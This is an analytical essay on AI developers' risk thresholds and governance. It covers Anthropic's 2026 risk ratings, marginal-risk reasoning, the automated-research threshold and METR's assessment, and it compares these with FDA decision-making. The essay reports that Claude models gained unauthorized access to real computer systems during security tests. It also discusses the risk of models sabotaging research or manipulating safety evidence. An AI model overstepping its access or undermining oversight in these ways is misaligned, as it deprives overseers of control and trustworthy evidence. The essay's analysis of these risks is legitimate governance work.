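Suppose a company treats the risk as unacceptable once a model lets 20 percent of novices complete a laboratory task. In tests, 12 percent succeed. The company thinks that better prompting could raise this figure by a quarter, and that tools released later could raise it by another third:

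12% × 1.25 × 1.33 = 20%

With the margin included, the model has reached the limit. Under Measure 4.2, the company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable, so it would have to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risk again.

The company still chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, and it could make the test easy to pass by setting either leniently. But the EU's AI Office can compare the decision with criteria the company has already written down.

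| | Closing test | Role of benefits | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Not part of the test | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google | Safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Can justify weaker security for model weights | Can justify weaker security for model weights |
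| EU code | Each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |
| Anthropic | Benefits justify the identified risks | Central | Anthropic must add further analysis if its argument depends on them |

Anthropic removed a ceiling on risk from its own policy in February 2026, but it still accepts one for legal purposes in Europe because it signed the EU code in 2025.

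### The August 2026 ratings

Under that policy, Anthropic's staff first assess the absolute risk from each threat, which is all the risk that remains after safeguards, regardless of what other companies are doing. They discuss whether the company has crossed the relevant threshold and whether it meets the standard it recommends for the whole industry. They then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors.

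Mowshowitz's commentary and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a cybersecurity perspective, both report these results from August 2026.

| Threat | Rating | Change since February |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Up from "very low" |
| Automated research and development | Low | Rating reportedly unchanged, but with less confidence |
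| Chemical and biological weapons | Low, but not negligible | Up from "very low" for known weapons; no reported change for novel ones |

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk because recent incidents had made it less sure of its argument, though it thought the argument probably still supported "very low". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of these incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Raising the rating was sensible, since an unexpected failure is evidence about the reliability of the whole assessment. Mowshowitz adds that "very low" was never consistent with the rest of the argument. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total misalignment risk cannot be lower than that.

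Anthropic retroactively changed its February risk rating for known biological weapons to "low" after discovering a gap in classifier coverage of its contractor traffic. The original rating had depended on classifiers that the company wrongly believed were running everywhere.

Confidence in the rating for automated research fell because the most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

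The table omits cyberattacks because Anthropic does not treat them as one of its core catastrophic threats. Mowshowitz finds this odd, given that incidents in cybersecurity tests raised the misalignment rating.

### Weighing the benefits

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report's benefits section, the company cites its alignment research, safeguards, support for some safety laws, refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and openness about risks. It also cites its cautious handling of Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release while selected organizations used it to find and fix software flaws. The company concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test.

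Neither the policy nor Mowshowitz's section-by-section account of the report mentions a common unit for comparing benefits and risks, or a margin by which benefits must exceed risks. The policy's only test is whether the benefits justify the risks, so a small surplus would apparently be enough. Someone who thought the benefits should be three times the risks could not tell from the published reasoning whether the company had met that standard.

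The comparison also weighs risks from particular models against benefits that come mostly from the company's existence and conduct. Anthropic could presumably keep doing alignment research and supporting legislation without Model 2, at least for a while. The case for deploying that model should therefore count only the benefits the company would lose by not using it.

Many of the listed benefits also depend on a comparison with competitors. Good safeguards at a leading company are valuable largely because a less careful company might otherwise lead. If Anthropic is wrong about what would happen without it, it has overestimated its benefits. The policy calls for extra analysis when such a comparison reduces the risks being weighed, but not when it increases the benefits.

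### How people interpret words for probability

Ratings such as "low" also mean different things to different readers. The best evidence on this comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent and "very unlikely" as one below 10 percent.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probability in each. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the official definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase. Answers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when people had the definitions. They also varied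 with people's politics and existing beliefs about climate change. Printing the range in the sentence brought the answers closer to the intended meaning and to each other.

Budescu and colleagues repeated the study with more than 10,000 participants in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). The pattern was much the same everywhere. In one sentence, "very likely" meant a probability above 90 percent, but most participants put it at around 70 percent.

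Anthropic's readers have less to go on, because Mowshowitz found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the report. The ambiguity also multiplies when an argument has several steps. Take Anthropic's claims that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm. Two readers could reasonably fill in these numbers:

| | First reader | Second reader |
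|---|---|---|
| Pervasive misalignment exists | 2% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail to mitigate the harm | 30% | 45% |
| Both | 0.6% | 4.5% |

Both readers can agree with the whole argument and still differ by a factor of 7.5. A third step would make the difference larger.

The IPCC experiments do not show what number people attach to a "low" risk of catastrophe. The panel's phrases mostly describe probabilities people encounter in daily life, and even a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe would alarm most experts. "Low" also combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so readers can disagree about both.

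Anthropic does give numbers for one threat, the development and use of a novel biological weapon. Mowshowitz reports that the company puts the chance that each capable group attempts this at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. With ten such groups, the low ends give:

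10 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 1 in 20,000 per decade

The high ends give 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2 percent a year. These totals match the range that Mowshowitz quotes from the report, and they appear to describe the whole threat, not only what Anthropic's models add. The top of the range is 20 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year discussed earlier for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, and the bottom is one-twentieth of that limit. A reader who saw only the word "low" could not tell whether the company meant a risk above or below the limit.

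Verbal scales also have too few levels to show small increases in risk. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for" previous models. A label such as "low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)" would show such increases and, judging by the IPCC experiments, would narrow the range of interpretations. If the company cannot defend numbers that precise, it could use a wider range, which would at least show readers how uncertain it is.

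### Marginal risk

By marginal risk analysis, Anthropic means an argument that its own systems are less risky than they seem once one allows for the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the company judges the absolute risk from AI across the industry to be high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, the Risk Report must cover four further matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
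- how this comparison affected the assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

With every threat rated "low" in August, these requirements presumably did not apply.

Such arguments are dangerous because small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic attack starts at 1 in 10,000 per year. Five developers each release four models a year, and each release raises the existing risk by 10 percent. Every developer compares its new model with those already on the market and decides that the increase is acceptable.

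| Releases so far | Annual risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0.15 in 10,000 |
| 20 (one year) | 6.7 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| 40 (two years) | 45 in 10,000 | 4.1 in 10,000 |

After two years the risk is 45 times its original level, though every release passed the test. The fortieth release adds about 41 times as much risk as the first but looks equally acceptable because the baseline has also risen. If the developers had agreed never to let the risk exceed twice its original level, the eighth release would have failed. Its developer would probably complain, with some justification, that the model was no worse than the seven before it. A fixed baseline limits the total risk but does not determine which developer should hold back a release.

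The standard reply is that one developer's restraint may not lower the total much. Suppose the same five developers have equally capable models, and attackers use them to carry out 50 attacks a year. If one company withdraws its model, most of its attackers switch to a rival, and 48 attacks still happen. The company gives up all of its model's benefits to prevent two attacks. The same calculation holds for each of the other four developers.

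The five marginal risks add up to only 10 attacks, yet if all five companies withdrew their models, all 50 would stop. No company's marginal analysis includes the other 40. So the reply can be correct for each company even while the industry does far more harm than any of them reports. This is a good argument for binding rules that cover every company, and a weaker one for accepting the present level of risk.

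The reply also fails in some cases. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability cannot argue that attackers would go elsewhere. Delay may be worthwhile even if rivals catch up, because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. The reply is also weaker for misalignment than for misuse. If Anthropic stopped using Model 2, no rival's model would have the same opportunity to sabotage Anthropic's research, although rivals might gain ground while Anthropic waited.

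OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but a company that only needs stronger safeguards than the least careful developer can still end up with weak ones.

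### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy now contains three narrower commitments in place of the old promise to keep the company's own risk acceptable. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
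| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

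The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither commitment to delay applies. This could matter soon. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the automation threshold, based on expected future models.

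Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for dropping unconditional commitments, one of which was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

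Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards it could not put in place alone. According to a RAND study it quotes, stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the next level of safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

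According to GovAI, the old policy also gave staff an incentive to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pause. Staff should be more likely to report a crossing honestly if the consequences are less severe, and the November announcement fits that prediction. However, the report is also less useful if the company has to do little in response.

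Critics mainly object that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. GovAI's researchers argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, while a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If the problem is that companies cannot act alone, they add, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

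Some critics also felt misled. The old policy had always contained an exception. In the first version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But this was in a footnote, and many people believed the company had bound itself to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the official who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

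GovAI's researchers nevertheless came to view the change fairly positively. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy anyway, and they preferred an openly conditional policy to an unconditional one that the company would not follow. That is a fair defence of the new wording, but it does not explain why the company could not have kept some firmer promises. The researchers suggest two such promises, to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals and to get board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability.

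Mowshowitz defends fixed commitments even where they seem to lead to the wrong decision. He thinks a company should sometimes keep its word despite real drawbacks, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons why a threshold should not count. He would still let it relax a rule on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a release is pending.

Anthropic can also hold a model back voluntarily. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. It had already postponed some releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). These decisions show that the company will accept some commercial cost without being required to,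 but not what it would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

According to CyberScoop, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes the delay will persuade other companies to support a wider halt. He has also suggested that Congress could authorise a federal centre to decide when a pause in training is warranted.

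## Anthropic's automated research threshold, 2024 to 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It had introduced the threshold in October 2024 and revised it four times since. The threshold exists because models that speed up AI research could lead a company to reach its thresholds for weapons or sabotage before its safeguards are ready.

### Five versions of the threshold

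Most of the reasons in this table come from the record of changes at the end of Anthropic's policy. The reason for the February 2026 rewrite comes from the policy's introduction.

| Version | Threshold | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development | Rapid, unpredictable progress could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess new risks, and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields |
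| March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | To clarify which thresholds call for safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | An "Automated R&D" threshold within a rewritten policy | One company cannot keep the risk from the whole industry low by acting alone |
| April 2026 | A revised definition of when a model or company meets the threshold | To reflect Anthropic's underlying intent better, after further discussion |
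| July 2026 | A further revision, under which AI must raise the overall pace of progress and not merely keep it from falling | To settle a case that had come up in discussion |

"Effective scaling" means growth in effective compute, which counts gains in efficiency as well as computing power.

The February rewrite changed the consequences of crossing the threshold more than any other revision did. Before it, a crossing could have stopped Anthropic's work. The rewrite turned the corresponding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not promise to follow alone.

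By April the threshold covered systems that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's risk assessments. The words "dramatically accelerate" are important because research could speed up greatly while people still do much of it. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk argument for missing this possibility.

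A numerical example illustrates the case behind the July revision. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Its computing power then grows more slowly, which would cut the improvement to 5 points a year without AI tools, but with them it stays at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the pace is the same as before.

Anthropic decided not to count AI help that only offsets the forces slowing progress. If the two continue to cancel out, the trend will probably stay level, and the company wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. This is reasonable for a warning about runaway progress, but it means that a company could depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned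 AI in high-stakes settings, which would cover some of the danger of relying so heavily on models.

Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The July 2026 test

A company can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is full substitution, where models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, a model that did the same work for $2.5 million would still be within the cost limit.

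The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has actually seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity. The link must also be such that, if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

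Progress has to be twice as fast as both baselines, so the higher one decides. These cases use an imaginary index again.

| Situation | Pace expected without AI | Fastest earlier pace | Actual pace | Doubled against both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for slower growth in computing power | 5 | 10 | 10 | No, only against the first |
| AI and new staff both speed up the work | 12 | 10 | 20 | No, only against the second |
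| AI alone speeds up the work | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |

The attribution condition is easier to satisfy because "plausible" is a low standard of proof. A low standard suits a warning, since establishing the cause with certainty could take a long time. The condition also gives no number for "substantially."

Even with the factor set at 2, staff therefore still have to choose an index of capabilities, estimate a hypothetical pace of progress, and decide which period of past progress was the fastest before AI contributed significantly.

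### Why doubling the rate squares the gain

In the policy's own example, a developer's computing power normally grows threefold in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. After two ordinary years, effective compute would have grown:

9 × 9 = 81 times

Growth of this kind multiplies each year, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain instead of doubling it. Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would mean progress was only 1.3 times as fast, because the developer would have reached the same gain in about 16 months at the old pace. In general, if the normal yearly gain is g and progress is r times as fast, the new yearly gain is g^r.

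| Pace compared with the baseline | Yearly gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.3 | 17-fold |
| 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |
| 3 | 729-fold |

If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient over that year to produce the 81-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run at three times its old rate for overall progress to double.

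Researchers' own work has to speed up even more, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking and coding do not translate fully into faster discoveries. In a simple model where labour and experiments are equally important, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of the speedup in labour. Applying that model to the policy's example gives these results:

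| Speedup in researchers' work | Speedup in algorithms | Speedup in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Doubling researchers' productivity therefore leaves a company far short of the threshold, and Anthropic warns in its policy against confusing the two. The table may even understate the gap. Cotra argues that discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speedup in labour has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that doubling Anthropic's progress by late 2026 would have taken a roughly tenfold speedup in labour.

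Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff put the speedup from their most capable internal model at about 12 times on average. Their average is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

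### The estimates from August

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reported that the company did not think it had met the threshold.

METR also read the private version, which put Anthropic closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

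METR calculated from the private report's figures that the acceleration on one leading indicator was 1.97. In the policy's example, this would mean a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because although both are accurate, "less than two" implies that the company was safely under the threshold.

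In its review of the report, METR called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. "Plausible" is weaker than "probable", so a reviewer could call a crossing plausible and still think it unlikely. Suppose she sees a 45 percent chance that the pace had doubled compared with the past. If it had, she sees a 60 percent chance that it had also doubled against the other baseline and that AI was a substantial cause. The chance of a crossing is then 0.45 × 0.6, or 27 percent, which is too high to rule out.

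### METR's November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a second estimate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The project ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves.

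Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the case relies mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A doubling on this index means gaining twice as many points a year.

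| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The evidence for a real acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number. An analyst who wanted a figure below or above 2 could have found a defensible method that produced it.

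METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged. With the newer internal models included, a lasting change looked more likely. He also reports that Anthropic's published estimates had risen in the weeks before, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a later system card for a Haiku model.

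METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. In interviews, one researcher described people trying far more ideas because AI had removed a day or two of work from each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

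### Whether these figures amount to a crossing

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, because progress had roughly doubled and AI was plausibly the main reason. This is a natural reading of the policy, and the attribution condition does look satisfied, since an 80 percent share is "substantial" by any ordinary standard.

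METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR noted that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 20 percent above METR's average, a pace 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 1.6 times the policy's.

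The other baseline is the pace Anthropic would have expected without AI. If overall progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times its old rate. The actual pace is then:

2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times the pace expected without AI

On a strict reading, this falls short. If AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to be double the pace expected without AI. Anthropic may not have intended such a demanding test, since the policy requires only a plausible and substantial contribution from AI. But the wording allows the strict reading, so two careful readers could accept every figure in METR's assessment and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

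The assessment is also strongest on well-specified tasks, which a computer can often grade, but the threshold covers capabilities in general. A model can get much better at running experiments without getting much better at choosing which ones to run.

### From the share offering to the announcement

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, and filed its prospectus with US regulators on October 26, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the prospectus's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. Anthropic argued that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved this.

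Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the company added material on how AI was speeding up its research and on the safety risks involved. The company now wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It had not determined that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

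Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

Later in November came the announcement that it had met the threshold, again on the basis of expected future models, as Zinner reported.

Within about a month, Anthropic presented self-improving AI as a business goal and then declared that it had met a threshold designed to warn of it. These statements are consistent, because faster research can make a company both more valuable and more dangerous. But they complicate the incentives, because a company selling shares may gain from telling investors that its research is speeding up, provided that meeting the threshold does not force it to slow down.

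### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Because the threshold includes the words "observe or expect," Anthropic could meet it without having a model that does. Suppose its current models have raised the pace of progress to 1.9 times the higher baseline, and staff expect the next model to raise it to 2.3 times. No existing model has doubled the pace, but the company expects the next one to, so it meets the threshold now if AI is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold even if Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, did not.

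It is sensible for a warning threshold to count expectations, because better security takes months to build and a company that waited until it had measured a doubling over several models would start late. The measurement is also slow, since a change in trend is hard to distinguish from one unusually good model until more models are released.

However, forecasts of this kind have been poor. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. A company relying on such forecasts would have concluded that it was far from the threshold.

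Anthropic also did not say how soon an expected doubling must occur. Under a literal reading, a company confident in 2026 of a doubling in 2030 would already meet the first condition. The November 2 filing used the word "imminently", which suggests that Anthropic had a much shorter period in mind. However, a stated period, such as the next six months, would let outsiders check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

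### What crossing required

Anthropic's policy sets out two lists of measures for this threshold, one for the company and a stricter one that it recommends for the whole industry. The policy does not require a pause when the company crosses the threshold.

For itself, Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
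- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside party

Anthropic could have started on all of these before crossing the threshold. They also overlap with its published safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and not "hard commitments".

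The industry list is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Since AI may by then have done much of the research behind the safety case, the developer has to consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence.

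Some of the policy's firmer duties depend on whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it matters whether Anthropic has observed a crossing or only expects one. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. Outside review becomes mandatory when a Risk Report covers such a model and is so heavily redacted that the public could not judge its conclusions. If only future models are expected to cross, this duty would seem to begin with the first Risk Report that covers one of them. The promises to delay development in certain competitive situations take effect earlier, because they also apply to highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

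### The measures of November 30

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

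Crossing the threshold may not have caused Anthropic to slow down, despite the timing. The policy did not make a delay automatic, and the company had said since April that it could pause for other reasons. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The same worries about fast progress could have led to both the announcement about the threshold and the delay.

The 14-day wait is the measure most closely connected to automated research, because it delays the use of each model to help build the next. Its direct effect is probably small. If Anthropic finished four frontier models in a year, its capabilities researchers would spend 56 days, or about 15 percent of the year, without the newest one. They could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the difference between the two. The wait would slow their work more if each new model were a much better researcher than the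 last, which is also when two extra weeks to examine it would be most useful.

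## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic wrote its automated research threshold, revised it four times, produced most of the evidence on whether it had been met, and then announced that it had. METR examined the evidence, but its opinion had no formal effect.

Threshold decisions involve the power to write and revise the threshold, produce the evidence, declare whether the evidence meets the threshold, and, in some cases, review that declaration. Giving one party more than one of these powers creates opportunities for abuse. An official who both writes and applies a threshold can reword it when the evidence is inconvenient. A company that tests its own product can stop testing once it gets the results it wants.

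| Power | Drug approval | Environmental review | AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | Congress, with interpretation by the FDA | Congress, with procedures from each agency | Mostly the company |
| Producing the evidence | The drug company, whose data FDA staff reanalyse | The agency, or the applicant under its supervision | The company, sometimes with outside testers |
| Declaring it met | FDA officials | Agency officials | Company executives |
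| Reviewing the declaration | Courts, in some cases | Courts | The company's board, and regulators in some cases |

Like AI companies, the Park Service judged its own project at Glacier Bay, but a conservation group could sue, and the judges could overrule it.

### Advisers and officials at the FDA

For difficult applications, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public before officials decide. The officials do not have to follow the vote. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021*, found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. These are the results for first approvals:

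| Committee's vote | Number of votes | FDA approved | FDA did not approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 147 | 142 (97%) | 5 (3%) |
| Against approval | 60 | 20 (33%) | 40 (67%) |

The FDA was about ten times as likely to depart from a committee's vote against approval as from a vote in favour. Some of the 20 approvals that went against a committee's vote may have followed new data from the company, so officials may not always have been rejecting advice based on the same evidence. The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer to a committee and what to ask. It held 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

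In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another of the same design. The FDA asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. An FDA statistician also objected. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid, the same basis it later used for lecanemab's first approval. The committee had not voted on that basis, so officials had in effect changed the criterion after the vote.

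Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of committee votes. In 2022 congressional investigators criticized the FDA for working unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, with which it had prepared a joint briefing document for the advisers. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, limited payment for the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned Aduhelm in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Lecanemab's later success gives some support to the officials' view that clearing amyloid can help patients, but it does not show that Aduhelm helped them.

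Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In May 2023 FDA advisers voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval, but the agency's reviewers recommended against it. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's center for biological products, sided with the advisers and approved the therapy for four- and five-year-olds who could walk.

A larger trial then missed its main goal. Treated boys scored only 0.65 points better on a 34-point movement scale than boys given a placebo, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Marks gave more weight to secondary results, such as how quickly boys could stand up. In June 2024 he overruled his reviewers and two senior officials and extended approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could not walk. He did not consult the committee again. In 2025 two teenagers who could not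 walk died of liver failure after treatment. That November the FDA withdrew approval for such patients and added its strongest warning to the label.

These cases do not show that officials should always defer to experts. In 2023 the two groups of experts disagreed about Elevidys, so Marks had to reject the advice of one of them. But because some people analysed the evidence and others made the decision, the disagreement was recorded. The FDA published its reviewers' objections and Marks's reply, so outsiders could see which judgment he had made differently.

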